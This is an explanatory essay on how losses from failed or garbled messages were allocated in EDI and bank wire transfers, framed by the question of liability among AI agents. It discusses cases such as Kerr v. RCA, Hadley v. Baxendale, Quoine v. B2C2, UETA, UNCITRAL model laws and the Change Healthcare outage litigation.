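# How liability was allocated when past interoperability standards outran institutions

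## Why does a technical standard not settle who pays when it fails?

An interoperability standard is a shared technical format or protocol that lets separately owned systems act on each other's messages. With one, a retailer's computer can place an order with a supplier's computer, or a bank in Chicago can instruct a bank in Geneva, without either side inspecting the other's equipment. A separate legal rule, called a loss allocation rule, decides who bears a loss, whether or not that party was at fault. In electronic data interchange, interbank messaging, card payments and internet routing, strangers' machines were acting on one another's messages before anyone had written such a rule for them. The question of who bears a loss has returned with AI agents (software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as ordering or paying, for a person or firm), since agents of different firms now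 also reach each other through shared protocols.

A lost telegram is a simple example of the problem. On May 15, 1922, the Kerr Steamship Company gave the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) a 29-word message in cipher for Manila, with instructions for loading a ship. RCA had no direct circuit to the Philippines, so its staff gave a copy of such messages to a cable company. This time somebody mislaid the copy, so nobody loaded the cargo, and Kerr lost $6,675.29 in freight. The charge for the telegram was $26.78. In *Kerr Steamship Co. v. Radio Corp. of America* (1927), the New York Court of Appeals had to decide which of those two sums RCA owed.

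A technical standard fixes what a valid message looks like and how one machine acknowledges another. It does not cover whether there is paper in the machine, whether a clerk carries the sheet to the right department, or whether the person who sent a correctly formatted message had any right to send it. In the case behind the Seventh Circuit's *Evra Corporation v. Swiss Bank Corporation* (1982), a Swiss bank's telex machine signalled that it had received an order to pay $27,000, and the bank then lost the order, even though the telex protocol had not failed.

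Each of these is a cross-party failure, meaning a loss that one participant, or an outsider, suffers because of an error, delay, fraud or breakdown at another participant. A firm that loses its own internal memo bears the loss itself. Once the memo passes between firms, somebody has to decide who bears the loss, and the engineers who wrote the format usually had neither the authority nor much reason to do so. They could have added a liability clause to the specification, but it would have bound only those who agreed to it.

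### The four systems

Electronic data interchange (EDI) is the exchange of business documents, mostly purchase orders, invoices and shipping notices, as structured data that the receiving computer can process without anyone retyping it. Any two firms that agree on a format can use EDI, and nobody runs it as a whole. Committees maintain the formats, and many firms hire intermediaries to carry or process their messages. American transport companies were exchanging documents this way in the 1970s, and the committee behind X12, the main American format, dates from 1979.

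Banks send each other payment orders, which are instructions to pay a stated sum to a named beneficiary. The main international network for these orders is SWIFT, a cooperative owned by its member banks. It went live in 1977 and at first admitted only banks. SWIFT carries the messages, while the money moves through accounts that banks hold with each other or through domestic systems such as Fedwire, which the US Federal Reserve runs, and CHIPS, a private clearinghouse in New York. By the end of 1982 SWIFT had 1,017 member banks and averaged 346,300 transactions a day (Tallackson and Vallejo, 1986, *International Commercial Wire Transfers*).

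Card networks carry requests to approve and settle purchases from the merchant's bank, called the acquirer, to the cardholder's bank, called the issuer. Visa and Mastercard run the best-known networks. Banks join directly, and merchants join through an acquirer. In 1958 Bank of America launched the card that became Visa, but it began licensing other banks across the country only in 1966, and until then few participants were strangers to one another.

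Internet routing has no central operator. Independently run networks use the Border Gateway Protocol, first published in 1989, to tell each other which internet addresses they can reach. To take part, an organisation needs a registered network number, some addresses and another network willing to connect to it.

SWIFT and the card networks each have a central body that can write a network rulebook (private rules that members accept by contract) and expel members who break it. EDI and internet routing have no such body, so no single organization can allocate liability through contracts with every participant.

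Wire transfers came into heavy use before there was settled law to govern them. Fedwire carried $84 trillion in 1983 and CHIPS carried $57 trillion, but in 1986 two practising lawyers, Tallackson and Vallejo, wrote that "No coherent body of law governs this area." They cite a 1980 United Nations survey that asked countries which laws or agreements determined when a payment became final. Seven countries, including Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, answered that they had none. The United States pointed to a Federal Reserve regulation whose wire-transfer rules covered only Fedwire.

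### What the general law offers by default

Somebody who loses money in a gap like this can still turn to contract law and negligence law, which both long predate the first of these networks. But they are hard to apply to a chain of strangers.

A contract binds only the parties who made it. Networks are chains of contracts, and the party that caused a loss is often two or three links away from the party that suffered it. In a card payment, the merchant has a contract with its acquirer, the acquirer with the network, the network with the issuer, and the issuer with the cardholder. Typically no contract links the merchant to the issuer, so if the merchant's carelessness costs the issuer money, the issuer cannot sue the merchant for breach of contract.

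Negligence is the obvious claim for a party with no contract, but courts often reject it when the loss is purely financial. *The Economic Loss Rule* (Farnsworth, 2016) defines pure economic loss as a loss of money without personal injury or property damage. For example, a trucker who destroys a bridge is not liable to a restaurant that loses business because its customers can no longer reach it. When a failure in a message system harms another party, the loss is usually purely financial too.

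Farnsworth, the Reporter (in effect, drafter) for the American restatement of this area of law, gives two main reasons for the refusal. People can divide financial risks in advance by contract, and a negligence suit would upset the division they chose. Financial losses also spread, as when a late delivery harms a retailer and then the retailer's customers, so one slip could bring liability without any clear limit. Farnsworth does not think these reasons support a blanket ban. The restatement, which members of the American Law Institute approved in May 2018, uses the term "economic loss rule" for a narrower bar on negligence claims between two parties over their contract with each other. Outside the settled categories, Farnsworth recommends starting out agnostic about whether to allow a claim.

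Some courts have held members of a network to its rules on who pays, even when those members have no contract with each other. In late 2012 hackers broke into the computers of Schnucks, a Midwestern grocery chain, and over four months stole data from about 2.4 million cards. The banks that issued the cards had to reimburse customers and replace cards. They sued Schnucks for losses they put in the tens of millions of dollars, beyond whatever the card networks' rules would return to them. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets, Inc.* (2018), the Seventh Circuit rejected the claim because the banks and Schnucks had all voluntarily joined a system whose contracts already provided a remedy. The networks had charged Schnucks a little over $1.5 million, but the size of the remedy did not matter to the judges.

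That reasoning does not apply to every network. An issuer chooses to join Visa, even if it never chose the grocer, but the owner of a website that goes offline because two distant networks mishandled a route has joined nothing comparable. Even among banks, the result can depend on what the record shows about their contracts. In 2013 another federal appeals court revived issuers' claims against a payment processor because the record did not make clear what contractual remedies they had.

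When the parties have a contract, the economic loss rule can be very hard on the party that suffers the loss. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights in July 2024 after the security company CrowdStrike released a defective software update. Their 2022 agreement capped CrowdStrike's liability and excluded indirect losses. In May 2025 a Georgia judge applied the rule to most of Delta's claims because two sophisticated companies could have contracted out of it, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Delta kept its gross negligence claim, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

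### A mill shaft and a telegram

Even if the party that suffered the loss has a good contract claim, there is still the question of how much it can recover. Lawyers distinguish direct losses, such as a misdirected sum or the interest on a late payment, from the knock-on losses covered by consequential damages, such as a valuable contract that fell through because a small payment was late. In message systems, the knock-on loss can be hundreds of times the direct loss.

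The limit on consequential damages comes from the English Court of Exchequer's *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). Millers at Gloucester gave a broken crankshaft to a carrier, Pickford & Co., to take to engineers in Greenwich, who needed it as the pattern for a new one. The carrier was slow, the mill stood idle for several extra days, and the millers sued for the lost profits. Baron Alderson held that a party who breaks a contract owes the losses that arise naturally from the breach, "according to the usual course of things". The party owes other losses only if, when the contract was made, both sides could reasonably have had them in mind as the probable result of breaking it. In practice, the customer has to tell the carrier about any special circumstances. Alderson reasoned that if the carrier had known of them, the parties might have agreed special terms about damages.

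Sending off a broken shaft does not stop most mills, since the millers may well have a spare. The millers therefore could not recover their lost profits, and the court ordered a new trial. The law report of this foundational case on notice leaves some doubt about whether the carrier had notice. The facts at the head of the report state that the millers' servant told the carrier's clerk that the mill was stopped, but Alderson's judgment treats the clerk as having learned only that this was a mill shaft and that the senders were the millers.

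Kerr's case applied the rule to a carrier of messages. The trial judge had awarded the full freight, reasoning that a long cipher cable from a steamship company obviously concerned business, so RCA should answer for the ordinary consequences of that business. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, for the Court of Appeals, disagreed. RCA could infer only that the message concerned business of some sort. It might as easily have concerned the sale of a vessel or the hiring of an agent, and nobody can name the natural consequences of an unknown transaction. The gap between market value and price is ordinary damage between a buyer and seller of goods, but for a company that merely carries a cipher message about the sale, the ordinary damage is the cost of carriage. Kerr therefore got $26.78, 0.4% of what it had lost. The U.S. Supreme Court had reached the same result for a garbled cipher telegram in *Primrose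 v. Western Union* (1894).

Cardozo admitted that the doctrine of notice had "an air of unreality", because telegraph clerks don't think about the meaning of the messages they handle. The New York Court of Appeals kept it anyway, partly because the companies had set their rates by it and partly because senders can insure. A sender knows what the message is worth and can buy matching cover, whereas the company would have to guess and raise everyone's rates to protect a few. Cardozo left any change to the legislature. The insurance argument seems the stronger of the two, but it is weakened by the fact that Kerr could do very little about how RCA ran its copying room.

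The notice test is even stranger when applied to computers. Unlike a message in cipher, an electronic purchase order lists the item, quantity and price in labelled fields that the receiver's software can read, but quite possibly no person ever reads them.

### What a good loss rule should do

*A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (Cooter and Rubin, 1987) argues that rules for payment losses should reduce losses, spread the ones that remain, and cost little to enforce.

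Reducing losses means putting them on whoever can prevent them most cheaply. American negligence law has a formula for this from Judge Learned Hand: a person is careless if they skip a precaution costing B when B < P × L, where P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. A court has to estimate all three. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed an easier task for the court, which is to decide only which party was in the best position to weigh these costs and act on the result. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", bears the loss whether or not it was careless.

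Suppose one message in ten thousand vanishes and each lost message costs $20,000, for an expected loss of $2 a message. If the receiver can log and check incoming messages for 10 cents each, while a confirming phone call would cost the sender $3, the receiver should bear the loss. If automatic confirmation cuts the sender's cost to 5 cents, the sender should bear it. The best allocation depends on the technology, so a rule that was sensible for telex may be wrong ten years later.

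The Kerr case shows why the least-cost test is hard to apply. RCA's staff controlled the probability of an error, but only Kerr knew how large the loss would be. In Evra, Posner read Hadley itself as a least-cost rule because the miller could have kept a spare shaft, but one could as easily say that the carrier should have delivered on time. A common solution is to split the loss, so that the party that handled the message bears the direct part and the party that knew the stakes bears the rest.

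Spreading a loss makes sense when nobody could sensibly have prevented it. A bank can divide the losses from a thousand frauds among a million customers, but a household that loses its savings cannot spread that loss. Spreading also weakens prevention, because a party that never bears a loss has less reason to avoid one. And the larger firm is not always better at spreading losses, if Cardozo was right that the sender of a telegram can insure against its failure better than the telegraph company can.

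Cheap enforcement matters most when the sums are small. A test of fault requires evidence and usually a lawyer, so it has almost no practical effect in a $60 dispute. Rubin (1997), in *The Code, the Consumer, and the Institutional Structure of the Common Law*, argued that the enforcement mechanism of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model commercial statute that American states adopt, severely disadvantages consumers seeking the remedies it grants them. A flat rule ("the bank pays everything above a fixed amount") avoids this problem, but it will sometimes put the loss on the wrong party.

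There may be no single best liability rule even for payments. Gillette and Walt (2008), in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, suggest that parties might prefer a short menu of payment methods, each with its own default allocation of risk. That works for a corporate treasurer, but a shopper at a till may not know which method carries which protection.

### Four dates

Comparing how quickly the four systems got their loss rules requires dating the same events in each. Live operation began when separately owned participants started acting on each other's messages in ordinary business, so for cards the date is 1966, not 1958. The first notable failure is the earliest cross-party failure that left a public trace, such as a judgment, an official inquiry or press coverage. This date is probably later than that of the actual first failure, since banks and trading partners have good reason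 to settle quietly.

The first private liability rule is the first contract form or network rulebook that assigned such losses among participants. The first binding public rule is the first statute, regulation or binding precedent that dealt specifically with that system's failures and applied to people who had signed nothing. General doctrines do not count, because otherwise the interval would end in 1854 for all four systems. If a system has no binding public rule, its interval has not ended.

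## Who bore the loss when an electronic purchase order was wrong or lost?

American companies had exchanged electronic documents for about fifteen years before lawyers published a standard contract for the practice in 1990. Electronic data interchange (EDI) has no operator to write rules for everybody, so until then a company that lost money on a bad message had only the old telegraph cases and general contract law to rely on.

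### The life of one order

Suppose a chain of hardware shops buys heaters from a manufacturer at $40 each. Such a purchase can be automated, as Boss, Weinberg and Woodward (1989) describe in *Scope of the Uniform Commercial Code*. A computer monitors the buyer's stock and generates and sends a purchase order when the stock falls to a set level. The seller's computer then acknowledges the order, arranges the shipment and bills the buyer.

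In the American X12 format, a purchase order is document type 850, and one line of it might read PO1\*1\*100\*EA\*40. PO1 marks a line of the order, and the fields after it give the line number (1), the quantity (100), the unit (EA, for "each") and the price (40). The software identifies 100 as the quantity only by its position. The X12 committee published its first standards in the early 1980s. The United Nations format, EDIFACT, is the usual choice in Europe. It became an international standard in 1987, when the International Organization for Standardization adopted its syntax.

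Early users seldom connected their computers directly. Most hired a value-added network, an intermediary that stores each message in the recipient's electronic mailbox until the recipient's computer collects it. If the heater manufacturer and the hardware chain use different networks, one network passes the message to the other, so an order can go through four sets of computers.

When the order arrives, the manufacturer's software returns a functional acknowledgement, which is document type 997 in X12. It confirms that the order arrived and that its required parts are in the correct form, but it doesn't confirm that the content is right. If a fault along the way has changed 100 heaters to 1,000, the order is still in the correct form, so the software will acknowledge it. An X12 order can end with an optional control total, the sum of all the quantities, which would expose the change.

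Before anyone drafted special contracts, the buyer usually bore the loss when an order went missing. An order is only an offer, so if it never arrives there is no sale and the seller has broken no promise. The buyer could sue the network, but a court following the Kerr telegram case would probably have awarded little more than the cost of sending the message.

Courts had conflicting telegraph cases to guide them on altered orders. In *Henkel v. Pape* (1870), a buyer telegraphed for three rifles, but the telegraph clerk sent "the" instead of "three". The seller, who knew the buyer had earlier been thinking of fifty, shipped fifty. The English Court of Exchequer required the buyer to take only three. In *Ayer v. Western Union* (1887), the telegraph company dropped "ten" from a seller's offer of laths at "two ten". The Supreme Court of Maine held the seller to the lower price because the seller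 had chosen to use the telegraph, but allowed the seller to recover the difference from the telegraph company.

### The contracts

A task force of the American Bar Association (ABA) took up electronic messaging in 1986. Its first concern was whether electronic sales were enforceable, since the Uniform Commercial Code generally requires a signed writing for a sale of goods worth $500 or more, and it was unclear whether a stream of data counted as one. In *The Commercial Use of Electronic Data Interchange*, Fry, Boss and colleagues (1990) concluded that the existing rules could not ensure that courts would enforce these contracts. They advised trading partners to use signed agreements with certain uniform terms until legislatures changed the rules, and they supplied a model agreement.

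The gas industry's version, the North American Energy Standards Board's *Model Electronic Data Interchange Trading Partner Agreement*, keeps much of the ABA form's structure. An order creates no obligation until the recipient can access it in its mailbox, and the recipient must then promptly return a 997 acknowledgment. Each party is liable for the mistakes of the network it hires, but if both use the same network, the sender is liable for it. Neither party owes the other consequential damages for a delay, omission or error in transmission, regardless of fault and even if it had been warned of them.

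Suppose the order for 100 heaters disappears in a cold week. The hardware chain has to buy 100 elsewhere at $46 each, which costs it an extra $600, and loses $5,000 of profit while its shelves are empty.

If the chain's own network lost the order on the way to the manufacturer's mailbox, the manufacturer owes nothing. The chain can claim against its network, though the network's terms of service quite likely cap what it will pay. If the order reached the mailbox and the manufacturer's network then deleted it, the manufacturer is liable for that network's error and owes the $600, provided a supply contract obliged it to fill the chain's orders. The chain bears the $5,000 in both cases. Under *Hadley v. Baxendale*, the chain could have claimed its lost profit if it had warned the manufacturer in advance, but this contract rules out that claim even with a warning.

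Leaving the loss with the buyer is harsh, though less so than it was for the Kerr Steamship Company, which had no way of knowing that RCA's staff had mislaid its telegram. A buyer's software can detect that no 997 acknowledgement has arrived and resend the order at almost no cost. Under the gas industry's model, the sender must retransmit if no acknowledgement arrives within an agreed time. A buyer who has this check and knows what an empty shelf costs can probably avoid most of the loss more cheaply than anyone else.

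The European Commission published its model agreement four years after the ABA's. The *Commission Recommendation relating to the legal aspects of electronic data interchange* (1994, 94/820/EC) contains the full agreement and a commentary. The recommendation is not binding, so the terms apply only between companies that sign them. Three of the agreement's articles are relevant here.

Under Article 5, the recipient must acknowledge a message only if the sender or the parties' technical annex requires it. The recipient then has one business day to send the acknowledgement and may not act on the order before doing so. If the recipient misses the deadline, the sender may treat the message as void, but only after notifying the recipient. The parties can also agree on a recovery procedure to try first.

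The right to void the order protects a buyer who wants to place it elsewhere. Without that right, the missing order might turn up a week later and leave the buyer with 200 heaters. The notice protects the seller, who may already be packing the goods if only the acknowledgement was lost.

Under Article 8, each party must keep a complete, chronological and unaltered record of all messages for at least three years after the transaction. The Commission's commentary calls this a minimum and notes that most member states required longer, often seven or ten years. The sender stores each message as sent, and the recipient stores it as received. So if the chain's log shows an order for 100 and the manufacturer's log shows 1,000, the order must have changed while an intermediary was handling it.

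Under Article 11, a party that hires an intermediary is liable for damage arising directly from the intermediary's failures because, according to the commentary, the party with the contract is best placed to sue. However, if one party requires the other to use a particular intermediary, the party that required it is liable. No party owes consequential damages, and none is liable for a failure caused by an obstacle beyond its control that it could not reasonably have foreseen or overcome.

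The clause about imposed intermediaries, which the gas industry's form lacks, could matter a great deal in practice because large buyers often tell small suppliers which network to join. Under the American form, a supplier that has to join the buyer's preferred network is still responsible for it.

A working party of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UN/ECE) recommended a third model, for international trade, in March 1995. Its terms on consequential damages and on each party's responsibility for its service provider resemble those of the other two.

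All of these contracts rely on records, and people disagreed about how much a record proves. Participants at a November 1992 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could not agree whether a system should offer cryptographic proof against a party who falsely denies sending a message (Saltman 1993, *Workshop on Security Procedures for the Interchange of Electronic Documents*). Some thought a judge or arbitrator should settle the matter by weighing the two sides' audit trails and believing the more trustworthy one. One participant suggested automatically logging the messages between the parties as a neutral record. Such a log would help most where the parties' own records differ, since each has an interest in its own version.

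### Whose act is an automated order?

Trading partners can settle by contract who is liable for a lost message. Companies without such a contract need a rule of attribution, which treats an automated message as the act of a particular person or company.

Courts readily held companies responsible for their computers' errors. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer reinstated a lapsed car policy, effective from before the driver's accident. The insurer blamed the computer, but the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the company to the policy, reasoning that a computer does only what people have programmed it to do.

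In 1996 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) turned this into a general rule in its Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a text for countries to enact. Under Article 13, a message counts as a company's if a system the company programmed to operate automatically sent it. The recipient may also treat a message as the company's if it properly applied a checking procedure the company had agreed to, even if an impostor sent the message. That protection ends once the company has warned the recipient and the recipient has had reasonable time to react.

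In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for the states to adopt, approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999. Forty-nine states have since enacted it, and New York has its own statute. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from their conduct.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. This can be proved by any means, including evidence that a security procedure worked. The drafters' official comment treats a program as its user's tool, so what the program does is the user's act. Under Section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. A hardware chain therefore cannot escape an order for heaters that its program placed by showing that no employee saw it.

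UETA gives the chain more protection against impostors than the UNCITRAL text does. If a thief sends an order in the chain's name, the manufacturer must show that the order was the chain's act, and passing a security check is only evidence of that. Under Article 13 of the UNCITRAL text, passing the same check can be enough to put the loss on the chain if the chain had agreed to use that check.

UNCITRAL returned to the subject in 2024 with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which lets parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, Article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, so a company does not become a party to the sale merely by writing the software or running the server. Like the 1996 text, the Model Law has no force until a country enacts it.

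### An order for 100 that arrives as 1,000

Attribution settles whose order it was, but not what was ordered. In an example from the official comment to section 10 of UETA, Buyer orders 100 widgets from Seller, but Buyer's own system changes the number to 1,000 on the way. The comment calls this a "change". Section 10 also covers an "error", such as Buyer typing 1,000 by accident.

The result depends on which checks the parties had agreed on and who carried them out. Suppose they had agreed that every order would include a control total and that Seller would compare it with the quantities received. Buyer's message arrives with a total of 100 and a line for 1,000 widgets, but Seller's software skips the comparison and Seller ships 1,000. Buyer may avoid the order because it included the total as agreed and Seller would have caught the change by making the comparison.

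Suppose instead that Seller had agreed to confirm each quantity and Buyer had agreed to read the confirmation. Seller's confirmation shows 1,000, and Buyer ignores it. Because Buyer skipped the check, it cannot use the rule, although Seller could. It makes no difference who sent the order or whose machine altered it. The drafters explain that the party who ignored the procedure was in the best position to avoid the mistake, so the statute in effect applies the least-cost test.

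If the parties had agreed on no procedure, or both followed one that failed to catch the change, their contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply under section 10 of UETA. American courts let a party escape a one-sided mistake mainly where the other party had reason to know of it, or where enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. UETA also protects an individual who mistypes an order to a machine that offered no chance to correct it, and the parties cannot waive that protection by contract.

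Avoiding an order only cancels it. Section 10 does not compensate Seller for the cost of making and shipping 900 extra widgets, or Buyer for the days it waited. It also does not cover the networks that carried the message, because it applies only to the two parties to the transaction.

Article 13 of UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce generally puts the loss on the buyer. The seller may assume that the order it received is the one the buyer meant to send, unless it knew of the error or would have known by taking reasonable care or using an agreed procedure. If an error changes an order to 1,000 units, the buyer must therefore take 1,000 unless the seller should have noticed. A seller that receives the same order twice may likewise fill it twice, unless it should have realised that the second was a copy.

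"Should have noticed" is an odd phrase to apply to software. If the chain has ordered about 100 heaters every month for five years, any clerk would query an order for 1,000, but a program will do so only if somebody wrote a rule telling it to. The Singapore Court of Appeal has dealt with this most fully, in a case about cryptocurrency.

*Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) concerned trades on Quoine's exchange, where B2C2 used a program that set prices automatically. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update its program that fetched prices from other exchanges, and orders disappeared from its market in ether priced in bitcoin. With too few prices available, B2C2's program offered ether at a fail-safe price of 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate.

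Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether to close their positions, and the only ether for sale was B2C2's. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described completed trades as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 must have known that nobody would pay such a price on purpose. But nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened. Because B2C2's program would always produce the same output from the same input, the majority looked to the programmer's state of mind. It asked whether the programmer, at any time from writing the program until the trades, had known or foreseen that someone could accept such an offer only by mistake, and had meant to profit from this.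 It found that the programmer had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin to protect B2C2 if something went wrong with the market data. It also held that the customers were mistaken about how the platform worked, not about the terms of the trades. The contracts stood, and Quoine had to pay damages for cancelling them.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that such a trader would have recognised a major error.

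Applied to heaters, the majority's test would be very hard on a buyer whose order changed in transit, because the chain would have to show that the manufacturer's programmer had foreseen orders like this and meant to exploit them. Few programmers think about such things, and a manufacturer would have little reason to ask them to. Mance's test, like the "reasonable care" standard in the 1996 text, gives the manufacturer a reason to add a line of code that holds any order ten times the usual size. That seems the better rule for ordinary trade, where the check costs little to add and both sides want the right number of heaters.

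UNCITRAL's 2024 text is closer to Mance's dissent in *Quoine* than to the majority's view. Under Article 8, a party may not rely on an action by the other side's automated system if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the relying party knew this or could reasonably have been expected to know it. *Quoine* concerned deterministic programs, and the trial judge expressly left for later cases what a machine "knows" if it can be said to have a mind of its own.

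### Why so few disputes reached court

There seems to be no reliable count of how many companies signed the model agreements. The American form had some influence, as the gas industry's version shows, but a form's availability on a website doesn't show how many companies signed it. Large buyers tended to write their own terms and present them to suppliers, and many partners probably exchanged orders with no special agreement. The European Commission presented its model partly as a way to spare small and medium-sized companies from having to draft their own.

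Reported cases about a lost or garbled EDI order are very rare, even though the system is widely used. Part of the reason must be that the messages were often right. EDI removes the errors clerks make when retyping orders, and acknowledgements catch many lost messages within a day.

The contracts also made lawsuits hardly worth bringing. In the heater example, a buyer that has given up consequential damages can sue for only $600, and it would be suing a supplier it needs again next month. The European commentary remarks that EDI relationships leave great room for settling disputes by negotiation. Where one side is much stronger, there may be little negotiation, since a large retailer can deduct a charge for a faulty shipping notice from the supplier's next invoice, and a supplier that wants to keep the account will often accept this. The lack of judgments is therefore weak evidence that losses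 were small, and no evidence that they fell on the right party.

One of the few American decisions from the period concerned an automated telephone ordering system, which raises questions similar to those about electronic purchase orders. In May 1986 Corinthian Pharmaceutical learned that the drug company Lederle was about to raise the price of a vaccine from $51 to $171 a vial. Corinthian quickly ordered 1,000 vials through Lederle's system, which gave it a tracking number. Lederle sent 50 at the old price and refused to sell the rest at that price.

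In *Corinthian Pharmaceutical Systems v. Lederle Laboratories* (1989), a federal court in Indiana ruled for Lederle because the tracking number Corinthian received was only an automatic record of its order, and Lederle had not accepted the order by issuing it. Anyone who treats a functional acknowledgement as a sale runs the same risk, which is why the gas industry's form lets the parties require a separate acceptance document.

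### Change Healthcare

The model agreements assume that a failure affects one order between two companies that know each other. They help much less when an intermediary that serves a whole industry stops working, as happened in American health care in February 2024.

American doctors and pharmacies send insurance claims through clearinghouses, which do for medical claims roughly what value-added networks do for purchase orders. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, the federal health department required X12 for most of these transactions. The department's rules mention trading partner agreements only to forbid parties from using them to alter the standard formats. They don't cover who bears the loss if a clearinghouse goes down.

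The largest clearinghouse is Change Healthcare, which belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of one of the biggest American insurers. The following account rests mostly on health care providers' allegations, as Judge Donovan Frank recounted them in *In re Change Healthcare* (D. Minn. 2025). The platform handled about 15 billion transactions a year, including more than half of the country's medical claims. On February 12, 2024, criminals used a low-level employee's stolen password to enter the network through a remote portal without multi-factor authentication. They went unnoticed for nine days, copied data on some 190 million people, and locked the systems with ransomware on February 21. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and took the platform offline to limit the damage.

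The platform was down for weeks, and the company had still not fully restored it months later. Providers could not check a patient's insurance, submit claims or receive payment. Some could not pay their staff or their rent. When claims got through, insurers rejected some as too late.

UnitedHealth's companies lent providers nearly $9 billion, which eased the shortage of cash but did not change who bore the underlying loss. The agreement required borrowers to repay within 45 business days of a notice, which Change could send only after its services had resumed and the delayed payments were "being processed". Twelve borrowers allege that Change demanded repayment too early. Frank allowed their claim to proceed because they allege that some of the delayed payments had not even entered processing.

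The providers' main claims are for the disruption itself, and a ruling of December 19, 2025 decided which of these could continue. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Change was careless. Judge Frank let the negligence claim proceed. Minnesota law imposes no general duty to safeguard data, but the companies' own weak security had allegedly created the risk, and an attack would foreseeably interrupt the service.

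Providers that reached Change through another intermediary had no contract with it. Many courts would reject their claim under the economic loss rule, as the Seventh Circuit rejected the banks' claim against the grocer Schnucks. Frank did not decide whether the rule barred negligence claims under Minnesota law, because the defendants had not argued that it did. They did raise the rule against other negligence claims, and it may well be decisive for providers in other states.

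Some providers' direct contracts with Change allegedly required it to take reasonable care of its network and to give prompt notice before a disruption of service, and Frank also allowed claims for breach of both promises. Claims that rested only on a promise to comply with HIPAA failed because it gives private parties no right to sue. Frank let the providers argue that the shutdown was a public nuisance, while acknowledging that no court had discussed this theory in a data breach case before.

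These rulings on the disruption apply only to the six plaintiffs whose cases fall under Minnesota law. For the others, Frank asked for more argument on the law of a dozen states, and *Pretrial Order No. 27* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the defendants until March 23, 2026 to file their replies. Who bears the losses from this one outage is therefore a separate question in each state where a clinic lost money.

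Under Article 11 of the European model, a party that makes the other use an intermediary is liable for the direct damage the intermediary causes. According to the complaint, Aetna, Kaiser and other health plans had exclusive arrangements with Change, so a doctor who wanted payment from them had to send the claim through its platform. If doctors and insurers had traded on the European terms, a doctor could have sought the direct cost of a late payment from the insurer, unless the insurer could show that the failure was beyond its control. The article excludes consequential damages, which would probably have included lost business and missed rent.

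Under a clause like the gas industry's, the doctor is instead responsible to the insurer for the clearinghouse the doctor hired, so a claim delayed by a clearinghouse outage counts as the doctor's late claim. An insurer that refuses such a claim as untimely also puts the loss on the doctor.

The patients whose data the criminals took have separate claims. MLex's *Change Healthcare data breach claims narrowed, not eliminated, by US judge* (2025) reports that their negligence claims survived but that Judge Frank dismissed their claim to enforce the providers' contracts with Change. Nebraska's attorney general sued in state court over the breach and the disruption, and a judge refused to dismiss the suit, according to Insurance Journal's *Nebraska Court Allows Data Privacy Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare to Proceed* (2025). Hughes (2026), in *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance,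 cybersecurity gaps for years*, reports that two groups of UnitedHealth shareholders have also sued, accusing the company of misleading investors and ignoring the security lapses that led to the attack.

In a letter to three state judges dated May 29, 2026, Frank (2026) counted 133 cases in the federal litigation and 53 more in state courts. The federal cases were in discovery, when the parties exchange evidence before any trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Pretrial Order No. 34* (2026) listed forgiveness of the emergency loans and a possible separate track for insurance companies' complaints on the agenda for a June hearing. In August 2026, two and a half years after the outage, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* added five more suits by providers and billing firms from a federal court in Tennessee. These plaintiffs had opposed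 the transfer, arguing mainly that their cases belonged in state court and that the federal courts had no jurisdiction over them. They also argued that their cases would stall until the judge decided whether the class actions could go ahead.

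## Who pays when a bank transfer arrives late or not at all?

Late payment did much of the damage in the Change Healthcare outage, and courts are still working out, state by state, who bears those losses. For transfers between banks, American law has had a settled rule since January 1991, more than a century after banks began sending money by wire. A bank that delays a payment owes interest for the delay, and a customer whose transfer fails gets the money back. A bank is liable for knock-on losses only if it agreed in writing to pay them.

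### How $27,000 gets from Chicago to Geneva

In 1972 Hyman-Michaels, a Chicago scrap-metal dealer that later became Evra, chartered a ship called the *Pandora*. It had to pay the owner twice a month at a bank in Geneva, the Banque de Paris et des Pays-Bas. Going by the facts in the Seventh Circuit's *EVRA Corp. v. Swiss Bank Corp* (1982), a payment by wire took four steps:

1. Hyman-Michaels told its own bank, Continental Illinois, to pay, and Continental took the money out of the dealer's account.
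2. Continental's London office telexed a payment order to Swiss Bank Corporation in Geneva, its correspondent there (a foreign bank with which it had a standing account relationship).
3. Swiss Bank deposited the money in the shipowner's account at the Banque de Paris.
4. Continental added the same amount to an account that Swiss Bank held in Chicago.

No money crosses the Atlantic. Swiss Bank ends up with $27,000 less in Geneva and $27,000 more in Chicago.

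The message (step 2) and the settlement between the banks (step 4) can fail separately. UNCITRAL's legal guide to electronic funds transfers considers a transfer low-risk when the two banks hold accounts with each other, because the receiving bank typically gets its money at the same time as the instruction. If the money comes later, the receiving bank may be entitled to wait for it before acting on the instruction.

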